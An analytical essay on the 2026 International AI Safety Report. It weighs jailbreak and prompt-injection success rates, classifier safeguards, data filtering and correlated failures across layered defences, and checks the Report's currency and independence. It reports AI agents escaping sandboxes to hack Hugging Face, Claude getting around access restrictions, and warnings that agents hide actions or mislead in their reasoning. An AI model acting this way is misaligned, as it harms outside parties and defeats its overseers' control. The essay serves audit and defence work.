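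The paper itself measures success by user session, and the rate was 12.7%. It was 5.7% when the attack came directly from the user and 27.1% when it reached the model inside other material, such as a web page or an email. Every model failed repeatedly, and on every type of behaviour that the organisers targeted. The count of 60,000 therefore supports the claim that none of these models was immune, but it does not measure how often attacks succeed, because larger prizes or another month would have raised it without any model being weaker.

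Bengio and colleagues also write in the February edition that the attacks made models violate "their companies' policies". But the rules in the competition were those of the simulated deployment, such as a rule that a medical assistant must not disclose another patient's records. A developer defending a filter against biological weapons could easily think the figure applies more closely to its own case than it does.

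After the competition, Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models. One query per behaviour produced violations for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and with ten queries the share came close to 100% for most models. That is about twice the "half" that the Key Update reports from closely related tests. The Key Update's later chart includes newer models, which may explain much of the gap. Anyone citing the ten-attempt figure should at least name the test and the models.

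The Report gives the least detail about *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Section 3.3 cites it among examples of systems with several layers of safeguards but gives none of its results. The researchers wrote a list of rules on permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained an input classifier and an output classifier on those examples. The output classifier scores an answer continuously as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway.

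They then invited 405 people to attack the system. About 183 were active, for an estimated 4,720 hours. The attackers had to find a single approach that drew detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports, but none described an approach that got all ten answers, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give.

That is impressive, but the version they attacked also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues later built a better version, which refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than a system without classifiers and used 23.7% more compute. It stopped over 95% of attacks in an automated test, but the human attackers never tried to break it. The best evidence of strength therefore comes from one system and the best evidence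 of usability from another. Someone who read only "very effective" and "extra compute" in the summary table could not know this.

According to section 3.4, removing harmful examples from training data can prevent hostile retraining "10 times more effectively" than defences added later. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a classifier then reviewed some of them. They then retrained the models on text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens (pieces of words), more than ten times as long as models with the older defences.

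The factor of ten thus measures how much retraining a model can withstand, not a tenfold reduction in misuse or risk. The researchers also tested a proxy for dangerous knowledge, mostly through multiple-choice questions, and did not train their models to compete with the best models of that size.

Bengio and colleagues caution that filtering may reduce beneficial capabilities. This is a sensible concern, but O'Brien and colleagues, whom they cite for it, found no loss of unrelated capabilities, and the filtering took less than 1% of the training computation. Sections 3.3 and 3.4 omit a limitation that O'Brien and colleagues state in their abstract, which is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found by a search tool. For an open-weight model with access to the web, this limitation matters more than a small loss of general ability.

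In all three cases, the Report states the direction of the finding correctly but omits the details an engineer would need to compare another system with the one in the paper.

### Ten attempts and a hundred

Suppose attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p. The probability that ten attempts all fail is (1 − p)^10. If attackers get through half the time within ten attempts, then (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, which makes p about 6.7%. An attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. The same safeguard could correctly be described in a compliance file as stopping 93% of attempts and in a newspaper as failing half the time when attackers get ten attempts.

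Real attempts are not independent, and results for a single model give some idea of how much this matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks on this Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate for one would imply 38% with ten, which is close to the measured rate, and 99% with 100, which is far above it.

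A likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. If attacks never succeeded on 37% of the test cases, and succeeded 7.5% of the time on each attempt against the rest, the success rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what the benchmark found. Other mixtures would also fit these three numbers, so the cases may not divide this way. But if they do, the 63% limit is not reassuring, because an attacker who happened to pick one of the weaker cases would almost always succeed with enough attempts.

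If some targets are much weaker than others, the average success rate of a single attempt must be higher than 6.7% for attackers to reach a 50% success rate within ten attempts. When attackers learn from their failures, the success rate of their first attempt would be lower than 6.7%, because later attempts are more likely to succeed. The conversion is good enough for checking whether two claims are roughly consistent, but a safety case should not present its result as a measurement.

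Testers also have to define what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition in which participants could make several attempts and look at the responses before submitting one for judging. A success rate per submission would therefore make the model look more vulnerable than a rate per attempt.

The setting can matter more than any of this. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts at an attack in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards lowered the latter rate to 57.1%, preventing about a quarter of the breaches. That reduction is useful but much smaller than people tend to expect from an extra layer.

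### Testing the Swiss cheese picture

Bengio and colleagues illustrate defence-in-depth in the Key Update with a "Swiss cheese" diagram. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. According to the caption, all current techniques are flawed, but layering them can offer much stronger protection. How much stronger depends on how much the holes overlap, which the diagram does not quantify.

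If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, the share of attacks that gets through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If instead 1% of attacks defeat every layer and the layers handle the other 99% as before, the share is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, eleven times as high. Someone who tested each layer separately would hardly notice the difference, because each would miss 10.9% of attacks instead of 10%.

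A fourth layer of the same quality would reduce the 0.1% to 0.01%, but the 1.1% only to about 1.01%, because the attacks that defeat every layer would still get through. The developer would do better to find out what those attacks have in common.

Repeated attempts make the gap more serious. The next table assumes that the attacker tries a new, randomly chosen attack each time.

| System | One attempt | Ten attempts | 100 attempts |
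|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Three layers, with 1% of attacks defeating all of them | 1.1% | 10.5% | 67% |

Even this favors the defender, because an attacker who finds a method that defeats every layer can reuse and share it until the developer notices.

There is some evidence that AI safeguards share weaknesses. Zou and colleagues found that attacks which worked on the more robust models tended to work on the others too, and that models from the same company had similar weak points. They warn of correlated failures. In the prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested, both classifiers were retrained versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they were guarding, and both learned from the same list of rules. This design is convenient, but shared blind spots would not be surprising.

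The same paper has the most useful figures on what each layer contributes. On a sample of prompts from the researchers' own bug bounty programme, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it, so the training did little here. Adding an input classifier stopped about six in seven of the remaining attacks, reducing the success rate to 2%. Adding an output classifier stopped three in four of those left, reducing it to 0.5%.

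These figures do not show whether the two classifiers fail independently. An auditor would also need to know the output classifier's miss rate across all attacks. If it misses 10% of all attacks but 25% of those that the input classifier has already missed, the two tend to miss the same attacks. Any developer with two filters could run this comparison, but it does not appear in Section 3.3, Section 3.4 or the Key Update.

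Combining safeguards helps when they have different weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtered training data with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Filtering protected the model well against retraining but not against dangerous information in the prompt, and circuit breaking had roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The combination held up better across most of the tests, but none of the defences withstood both kinds of attack used together. The Key Update similarly warns that sophisticated attacks designed to break each layer can defeat several layers at once.

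The diagram's four slices also serve different purposes. They are training, deployment safeguards, monitoring after deployment, and the resilience of society. The Key Update's example of monitoring is watermarking, which is useful only once the output exists. It might help expose a fake video, but it would not stop a user from reading instructions for making a pathogen. Multiplying miss rates makes sense only for layers that could each have stopped the same harm. An attacker using an open-weight model can also leave out the deployment safeguards.

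### Setting a pass mark

The Report does not give enough information to set a pass mark for the example filter. A usable pass mark has to specify which attacks the testers will use, how many attempts they get, what counts as a success, and how many harmless requests the filter may refuse. It also has to apply to a particular product. Of these details, Sections 3.3 and 3.4 give only the number of attempts, and only for one chart.

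The choice of attacks alone can decide a safeguard test's result. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude models with safety training but no classifiers let through 14% of attacks in one test and 86% in another. The first test used a sample of prompts from the human attackers, most of which drew little harmful detail even from a model with no safety training. For the second, the researchers generated attacks on a different subject and kept only those that worked on a model with no safety training. If the pass mark had been 15% or fewer attacks let through, the first test would have approved a model with no classifiers.

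Knowledge tests can also be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a standard set of four-option biology questions, where random guessing would score 25%. They had to remove many questions before the scores were a useful measure of what a model knew.

The original papers offer something closer to a rule. When Sharma and colleagues adjusted the sensitivity of their improved classifiers, they chose the setting that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was an increase of 0.5 percentage points on a set of ordinary multi-turn conversations, and they allowed 5% on two other sets. An auditor could use the same rule with limits that suit the product. The auditor would still have to decide what miss rate is low enough, which depends on how much harm a single successful attack could do.

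The test should also cover the whole product. One attacker in the same programme seemed to have beaten the classifiers completely, but the researchers then found a programming error that a test of the classifier alone would have missed. The error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response.

The Report supports the claim that there is no accepted threshold for judging safeguards adequate. Section 3.3 states that best practices are not yet established, and the Key Update states that there are few shared metrics for judging safeguards. A developer can cite these passages to explain why it had to choose its own threshold, but it will have to justify the threshold it chose with its own tests.

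## Checking whether an entry is still current

A developer that has to set its own pass mark will still want to cite the Report for which safeguards exist and how well they work. In December 2026, the February edition is ten months old. Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025, so the evidence is at least a year old and may be older.

### How to date an entry

Most sentences in section 3.3 are based on a paper or company document, which usually describes a test run even earlier. For instance, the 60,000 successful attacks come from a July 2025 paper about a competition held that spring. By December 2026, those attacks are about 20 months old.

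A check can go in this order:

1. Write down the edition and any date in the sentence or caption. Bengio and colleagues date some statements themselves, such as their list of the Code's Signatories "as of December 2025".
2. Find the citation in the reference list and note the date of the source.
3. Open the source and find out when its authors ran the test, and on which models.
4. Look at what developers have published since. This includes the system card (the document on testing and limitations that comes with a new model), the current version of the safety framework, and any reports on risks or incidents.
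5. Search for later papers that repeat or dispute the result.
6. Record whether the newer evidence replaces the entry, supports it or leaves it as it was, and give the date of the search.

Looking through the developers' documents takes the longest because they appear in several places. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model, a risk report every three to six months, and separate reports in between. One of these separate reports, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes Anthropic's model Claude getting around access restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Someone who read only the latest system card could easily miss these cases.

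The reference list also gives an idea of the usual delay. The next table divides the first hundred references that section 3.3 adds to the list into groups of ten and shows the first preprint in each group. It uses preprints because their identifiers include the month they were posted.

| Subject of the preprint | Posted | Age in February 2026 | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of attacks on language models | October 2023 | 28 months | 38 months |
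| Test of harmful behaviour in AI agents | October 2024 | 16 months | 26 months |
| Loss of safety in AI agents | May 2025 | 9 months | 19 months |
| Unlearning | February 2024 | 24 months | 34 months |
| Attacks on layered safeguards | June 2025 | 8 months | 18 months |
| Watermarks for open-weight models | February 2025 | 12 months | 22 months |
| Detection of AI-generated media | February 2024 | 24 months | 34 months |
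| Filtering of training data | March 2025 | 11 months | 21 months |
| Limits of learning from human feedback | November 2023 | 27 months | 37 months |
| Supervision of superhuman AI | December 2024 | 14 months | 24 months |

The median preprint was 15 months old when the edition came out and is 25 months old in December 2026. The sample is only ten papers and excludes journal articles and conference papers, some from 2020 to 2022, so the true figure could be higher. A reader without time to check a citation can assume that the evidence behind a statement in section 3.3 is about two years old. How much that age matters varies widely between statements.

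### Framework versions

The comparison of company frameworks in section 3.2 went out of date three weeks after the edition came out. It describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's public history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026) shows that version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic made three smaller revisions by the end of May, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

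A new version may change very little. Version 2.2 only amended a footnote about which insiders Anthropic's security standard covers, but version 3.0 was a comprehensive rewrite. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required, which it called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

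The Report's row for Anthropic sets out the AI Safety Levels one by one. The new policy is instead built around a roadmap of detailed safety goals and a regular Risk Report that quantifies the risk from all the models Anthropic has deployed. In version 3.4, the notes on the levels are in an appendix. An auditor who used this row to check Anthropic's compliance would be checking it against a policy the company has replaced.

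Anthropic's thresholds have also changed. Version 3.1 clarified that one threshold refers to AI doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A developer that modelled its own threshold on Anthropic's should therefore check which version it used.

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind documents in the comparison date from 2025. Anyone relying on those rows should first look up each company's current version, since Anthropic's row was accurate for only three weeks.

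### Attack rates and coding tasks

The chart behind the "about half within ten attempts" figure ends with models from August 2025, and all the leading models of December 2026 are newer. Claude Opus 4.5's result on a related benchmark, 33.6% with ten attempts, fits the chart's downward trend, but that model has successors too. The Report's figure therefore applies only to models up to the middle of 2025. If a risk management file needs a current rate, it has to come from the system card of the model the file covers.

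The comparison only works if the system card reports the same kind of attack, the same number of attempts and the same safeguards. Otherwise a lower rate may only mean an easier test. According to the chart's caption, each point shows how a model did shortly after its release. Attackers share what they learn, so a rate from the month of release may be too favourable a year later, even if the model has not changed.

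According to the edition's list of key developments, AI agents can reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The strongest agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If the threefold yearly growth had continued, the figure would have reached only about an hour and a half by December 2026.

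But "often" is a weaker claim than "reliably", so the two statements do not measure quite the same thing. The half-hour statement is still true, but it greatly understates present ability.

This matters for safeguards because a threat model includes assumptions about which tasks an attacker can delegate to the AI. A developer that took the half-hour figure from the Report might assume that a person has to combine the steps of a long attack, and so monitor only for requests about single steps.

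### A warning that later evidence supported

Some entries have held up well, including the warning by Bengio and colleagues that reliable testing before release had become harder. A week after the Report was published, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out confidently that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research ability, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Instead of relying on them alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by its new model, Claude Opus 4.6. An author who cites the Report on the limits of testing can add this example of a developer describing a similar difficulty with its own models.

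### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet and hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

The breach is directly relevant to the Report's entry for sandboxing, which means restricting an agent so that it cannot act directly on the outside world. The summary table describes sandboxing as "an effective way" to limit harm and lists only one weakness, that a sandboxed agent cannot do some useful tasks. It does not mention that an agent might escape. The cited source helps explain the omission, because it is a 2023 conference paper about AI controllers for cyber-physical systems, meaning machinery and other equipment under computer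 control. That paper may be sound, but it is weak support for the claim that a sandbox will contain an agent with the hacking skills of 2026.

In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the breach. The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two explanations. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. The other, which worries the panel more, is that agents trained as they are today may adopt goals nobody gave them, deliberately break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel concludes that stopping this incident does not guarantee that humans can reliably control agents. It leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them.

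The first explanation is less alarming for sandboxing as a method, since the failure of a badly built sandbox is little evidence against a good one. But if a leading developer can overlook the basics, an assessor needs more than the word "sandboxed" in a compliance file. The file should show who tried to break out and how. The second explanation would affect most safeguards in section 3.3, because their designers mainly had human attackers and careless models in mind. It also fits the Report's warning that training can teach a model to mislead in its written reasoning, although the panel is describing what agents do rather than what they write. A safety case that relies on reading a model's reasoning should therefore show that no part of the training penalised that reasoning, even by accident.

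The panel's brief reviews incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, and doesn't reject them. Panel member Qinghua Lu warns that these methods may not be enough as agents become more capable, and calls for assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it. An author can therefore still cite the Report to support defence-in-depth, but should not present layered safeguards as sufficient for an autonomous agent.

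The February edition's executive summary also states that current systems "lack the capabilities" to pose risks of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues mean scenarios in which AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The Hugging Face breach ended, so it does not strictly contradict that statement. But Bengio himself said in September that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system. Quoting the February sentence as reassurance in December would be misleading, even if the citation gave the right edition.

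### Practices that have grown since February

Outside evaluation has grown since the edition came out. Bengio and colleagues wrote that external assessments of whether companies follow their own frameworks were limited. Anthropic has since committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of its employees. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), confirms that they have started work and includes embedded evaluators among five principles for future legislation.

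Amodei adds that a White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry. But one company's voluntary arrangement is not a standardised external audit, so it does not disprove the Report's related remark that no such audits exist.

Governments have also become involved before release. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments. The public release followed on 9 July.

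The Report's tables include red-teaming, but the way developers do it has changed. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as many serious ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty programme together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it had compared with bug bounties run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. This is Anthropic's judgement of its own work. Still, a developer that tests a similar filter only with a few human attackers can no longer assume that it is using the best available method.

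Safety arguments have also become more detailed. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, show a chapter on misaligned models that builds its argument from eight numbered claims, including that the threat modelling is sufficient, followed by a section on the argument's limitations. This structure is close to a safety case, though it is not labelled as one. The structure does not show that the argument is right, but it weakens any claim, based on the November 2025 Key Update, that developers hardly use safety cases.

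Monitoring has also changed. To catch misuse, a developer usually has to keep records of what customers do, which some businesses will not accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a system that stores these records in cloud infrastructure under the customer's control. The company calls its misuse detection "state-of-the-art", but a seller's use of the phrase is not evidence that a product meets any of the legal definitions.

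The newest practice is to hold a model back. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, as Amodei announced in the same essay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as ensuring that safety and security measures keep pace with development. A single company's decision from less than a week ago is not best practice under the Code. But the developer with the leaky output filter should expect an assessor to raise the pause, because a leading competitor has treated weak filters as a reason not to release.

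Embedded evaluators may matter more for the Code than one company's example suggests. The Code's state of the art covers governance, and a practice does not need wide acceptance to count. A Signatory with excellent filters could therefore still have to explain why nobody from outside has examined them.

### What ages fast and what ages slowly

Version numbers, rates and counts go out of date fastest, because a single release or announcement can change them. Counts also depend on definitions. The February edition gives "at least 700 million" weekly users of leading AI systems in one place and "almost a billion" people using AI in daily life in another. Both may be right, but a file that quotes either figure needs to include its date and definition.

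Statements about how widely developers use a method go out of date somewhat more slowly, but they are riskier to cite because they look permanent. One example is the remark that interpretability tools have seen little use in products. These statements are the most relevant to "best practice" in the Code, so they are worth rechecking each time they are cited. Words such as "current", "so far" and "to date" are a warning sign.

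Types of method stay current much longer. Developers still train models on human feedback, filter inputs and outputs, and put agents in sandboxes. Limitations also stay current when they follow from how a method works. Adversarial training needs examples of the failures it is meant to prevent, and nobody can recall the weights of a model that others have downloaded. A new system card is unlikely to change either limitation. A list of limitations can still be incomplete, as the sandboxing entry was.

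Key Updates narrow the gap temporarily but do not close it. The November 2025 update covered attack rates for models up to July 2025, so its chart was about four months out of date when published, a modest improvement on about six months for the February edition. Both updates came out late in the cycle, nine and ten months after the January 2025 edition, and the next full edition replaced them within four months.

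No Key Update appears to have come out since February 2026, so no supplement covers the rewrite of Anthropic's framework, the Hugging Face breach or the embedded evaluators. The UN panel's brief came out about two months after the breach, a shorter delay than in either series of the Report, but it covers only that incident. For most current rates and versions, an author still has to rely on documents from the developers, who have an interest in how those numbers look.

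## Judging the Report's authority and independence

The Report's main advantage over developers' own documents is that most of its writers work for universities and non-profit institutes. That adds to its scientific authority, meaning how far readers should believe its findings. Scientific authority is separate from normative force, meaning how far a document obliges people to act, and a document can have either one without the other. A physics textbook, for example, can be authoritative without obliging anyone to do anything.

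### Who wrote it and who had the last word

More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, but Bengio and colleagues describe a smaller writing team of over 30 people, headed by the Chair, two lead writers and three chapter leads. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to 24 senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers used the comments "where appropriate".

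The senior advisers disagree about how dangerous AI is. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell have long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI, with catastrophic results. Arvind Narayanan is much more sceptical. He and Sayash Kapoor, who is in the writing group, argue that AI is a normal technology that will change society gradually. A draft that both camps have read is less likely to present one camp's opinion as settled. Another adviser, John McDermid, specialises in safety-critical systems, which may reassure readers from safety engineering. But according to the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent any individual's views, so citing the Report cannot prove that Hinton and Narayanan agree on a claim.

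Bengio and colleagues write that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content. That discretion seems to have been independent of governments but not of the Chair. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the principles and procedures, gives the Chair the final decision on scope, choice of writers and wording. The Chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides, and panel members who still disagree may have their views recorded in a footnote or appendix. The February edition has no such appendix, but recording dissent is optional, so this doesn't prove that every panel member agreed with every finding.

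These procedures formally covered only the interim version and the January 2025 edition, and the government intended to review them before any later edition. The government's web page records a new list of panel members in July 2025 but no new rules. The February edition's own, shorter account is therefore the better source for how that edition was produced.

### What the disclaimers rule out

According to the February edition's disclaimers, the panel "provided technical feedback only", and the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Bengio and colleagues call the discussion of risk management in Section 3.2 "descriptive" and note that acceptable risk thresholds may vary between regions, so citing a practice from that section as an international requirement contradicts the source.

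Descriptions of the Report can mislead readers about who wrote it and what it says. In its press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the Office of the Chair describes the Report as "backed by" the panel and "authored by" over 100 experts. The office also says AI can complete some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours", whereas the edition's own list of key developments gives half an hour for tasks that AI completes reliably. The recommended citation lists all 32 panel members as authors, including the chief scientific adviser of the British department that published the Report. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* states that the Report "calls for" tools to detect AI-generated content, but Bengio and colleagues discuss such tools without recommending them.

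Despite its disclaimers, the Report is useful as evidence of fact, just as a medical textbook can help a court decide what doctors knew in a given year. It can help establish that several developers follow a practice, but the court must use the rule it is applying to decide whether a particular developer should have followed it too.

### Why the United States is missing

The February edition lists nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The description "over 30 countries and international organisations" is therefore correct, but a compliance file that shortens it to "over 30 countries" is wrong.

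The United States declined to support the final version of the latest *International AI Safety Report*, though it had commented on earlier drafts, Bengio confirmed at the February launch. The American government does not appear to have given a public reason. The British government's list of the Report's panel members, updated in July 2025, still named a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, and Bengio and colleagues still counted 30 countries in the November 2025 Key Update.

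A general US retreat from international bodies seems a more likely explanation than an objection to particular findings. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. It and Paraguay also cast the only votes against appointing the members of the UN's AI panel, while 117 countries voted in favour, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, a report from the UN information centre UNRIC. This evidence is circumstantial, and the US government may have disliked the content as well.

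The absence of the United States matters little for the science, because researchers at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Princeton helped write the edition or advised on it, and several of the largest American AI companies reviewed it. It matters more for claims about political support. The United States produced almost two-thirds of the notable AI models of 2024, according to a chart in the edition, so nobody can present the Report as a consensus of the governments that oversee the leading developers. A British or EU regulator still has no reason to discount a finding because of the absence, since the other governments did not endorse the findings either.

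### British funding and the Chair's other roles

The British government commissioned the Report and pays for much of the work. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat are at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The other five are at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025), a procurement notice, announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila to recruit and pay the writers and production staff. The department argued that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio, whom a minister had appointed as Chair.

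British officials have some opportunity to influence the text through the secretariat, which under the 2024 procedures advises the Chair on whom to recruit, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. But the secretariat cannot decide the content, and nominees from 28 other countries, including China, would probably notice a draft that favoured British policy.

*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) raises a narrower concern about Bengio's overlapping roles. Besides chairing the Report, he joined the advisory board of the UK institute's Alignment Project, a research fund. He also leads a project at LawZero, the non-profit he founded, which the fund supports with a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months. In answer to a question in the House of Lords, the government said that the board plays no part in choosing grants, but it did not say what interests the members had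 declared or whether any had recused themselves. The government also prepared a conflict-of-interest assessment for the Mila contract, but a minister would confirm only that the assessment exists.

Kahl complains that each institution checks its own decision and perhaps none checks how the roles fit together, but makes no allegation against Bengio. The UN did assess declarations of interests before nominating the members of its AI panel. The Report's 2024 principles call for openness about contributors' interests. The February edition's list of contributors gives affiliations, including Bengio's post at LawZero, but not grants or other appointments.

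Bengio also campaigns publicly. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, he called for mandatory licensing of frontier AI and compulsory liability insurance. He accused a handful of companies and countries of "taking reckless risks with humanity’s fate". A developer could object to an unfavourable passage on the grounds that the person with the final say on its wording had taken sides. LawZero might also benefit if existing safeguards are weak, because its work would look more valuable. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* describes its aim as an AI that provides guardrails for AI agents.

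The text itself is the best reply to the concern about the Chair's views, since a Chair using the Report to promote a cause would probably not have approved the February sentence playing down loss of control. People with strong opinions can also write accurate surveys, particularly when sceptics read the drafts. The concern is more serious for the Report's scope than for its individual findings, because a reviewer can point out a misreported paper, but the Chair decides which risks get a section.

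### Companies as reviewers and sources

Eighteen companies reviewed the February edition, and at least eight of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, are among the 12 whose safety frameworks it compares. Those companies could correct mistakes about their own policies, but they could also press for more favorable wording. Bengio and colleagues do not appear to have published the comments, so outsiders cannot tell what changes the companies requested.

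Thirty organisations also reviewed the draft as civil society. They are an imperfect counterweight, since one, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry, and five others employ someone on the writing team. Still, the final text contains passages that companies are unlikely to have requested, such as one reporting the argument that developers' incentives are poorly aligned with thorough risk assessment.

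Companies also supply some of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside a reference if a for-profit AI company published it or more than half of its authors are affiliated with such a company. Of the 216 distinct sources in section 3.3, 42 (about 19%) have an asterisk. This share is fairly low, but it varies a lot between topics.

| Topic in section 3.3 | Sources cited | With an asterisk |
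|---|---|---|
| Chart of attacks succeeding within ten attempts | 2 | 2 |
| Chain-of-thought monitors (table entry) | 5 | 4 |
| Content filters (table entry) | 3 | 2 |
| Adversarial training (table entry) | 3 | 1 |
| Unlearning (table entry) | 4 | 0 |
| Human oversight (table entry) | 5 | 0 |

Content filtering is the only safeguard that the summary table calls "very effective", and the sources it cites for this are mainly from companies. The judgement may still be right. Only a company can test a filter on its own live traffic, and Sharma and colleagues openly published the 44% refusal rate that made Anthropic's prototype unusable. But a developer can end up citing itself without noticing. If an Anthropic engineer used the ten-attempt chart to support a safety case, part of the evidence would be Anthropic's own system card. An assessor should trace such a citation to its source before counting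 it as independent support.

The asterisk also does not cover the writers' own research. Stephen Casper, a member of the writing group, is the second author of the paper behind the claim that filtering training data works ten times better than later defences, but the paper has no asterisk because it doesn't meet the definition. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field because the people who know the literature best have often contributed to it.

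### Objections to the content

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe calls the January 2025 edition's main conclusions comprehensive and informative, but objects to how the field frames safety. Dobbe writes from the tradition of system safety, which studies how accidents arise from interactions between components, people and organisations. Accidents can happen even when every component works as intended, so a reliable system is not necessarily safe. For example, a filter can reliably block everything its designers specified and still not prevent an attack with a pathogen they left off the list.

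The January 2025 edition concluded that the best technical approaches offer no quantitative risk estimates or guarantees like those in other safety-critical fields. Dobbe finds this unsurprising and argues that policymakers and engineers need a different way of analysing risk.

Dobbe was an informal reviewer of the February edition. That edition's tables include system safety analysis, and section 3.3 acknowledges that a safeguard's effect depends on its social and organisational setting. But the chapter treats most technical safeguards one by one, so the objection still applies. An engineer who wants to show that a whole product is safe will need a method that the Report only mentions.

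The choice of risks can also be criticised, especially since the February edition dropped bias and privacy as separate topics. Bengio and colleagues reply that they want to complement assessments that have a broader remit, such as the UN panel's. That is a sensible division of labour, but it means that a risk's omission is not evidence that the risk is small.

Sceptics of extinction risk object that the January 2025 edition used phrases such as "impending risk" while admitting that the evidence was limited, and that it cited speculative papers on loss of control. The February edition treats uncertainty more even-handedly. Bengio and colleagues warn there that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and that waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. They also separate risks with documented harms from those that remain uncertain.

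Many of the Report's sources are preprints, which researchers post before other experts have formally checked them, and this may make readers from medicine or engineering uneasy. The 2024 procedures deliberately allow such sources because the field moves quickly, but require them to be of high quality. One criterion in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) is that a source must clearly describe its methods. This is a weaker check than peer review, but waiting for journals would have made evidence that was already more than a year old even older. If a safety case depends on a figure from a preprint, its author should check whether a journal or conference has since accepted the paper.

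### Comparison with climate assessments

In February 2024, the UK government said best practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had inspired the Report's guiding principles. The IPCC is the UN body that assesses climate research. Its authors, like the Report's, survey existing work, respond to outside reviewers and avoid prescribing policy.

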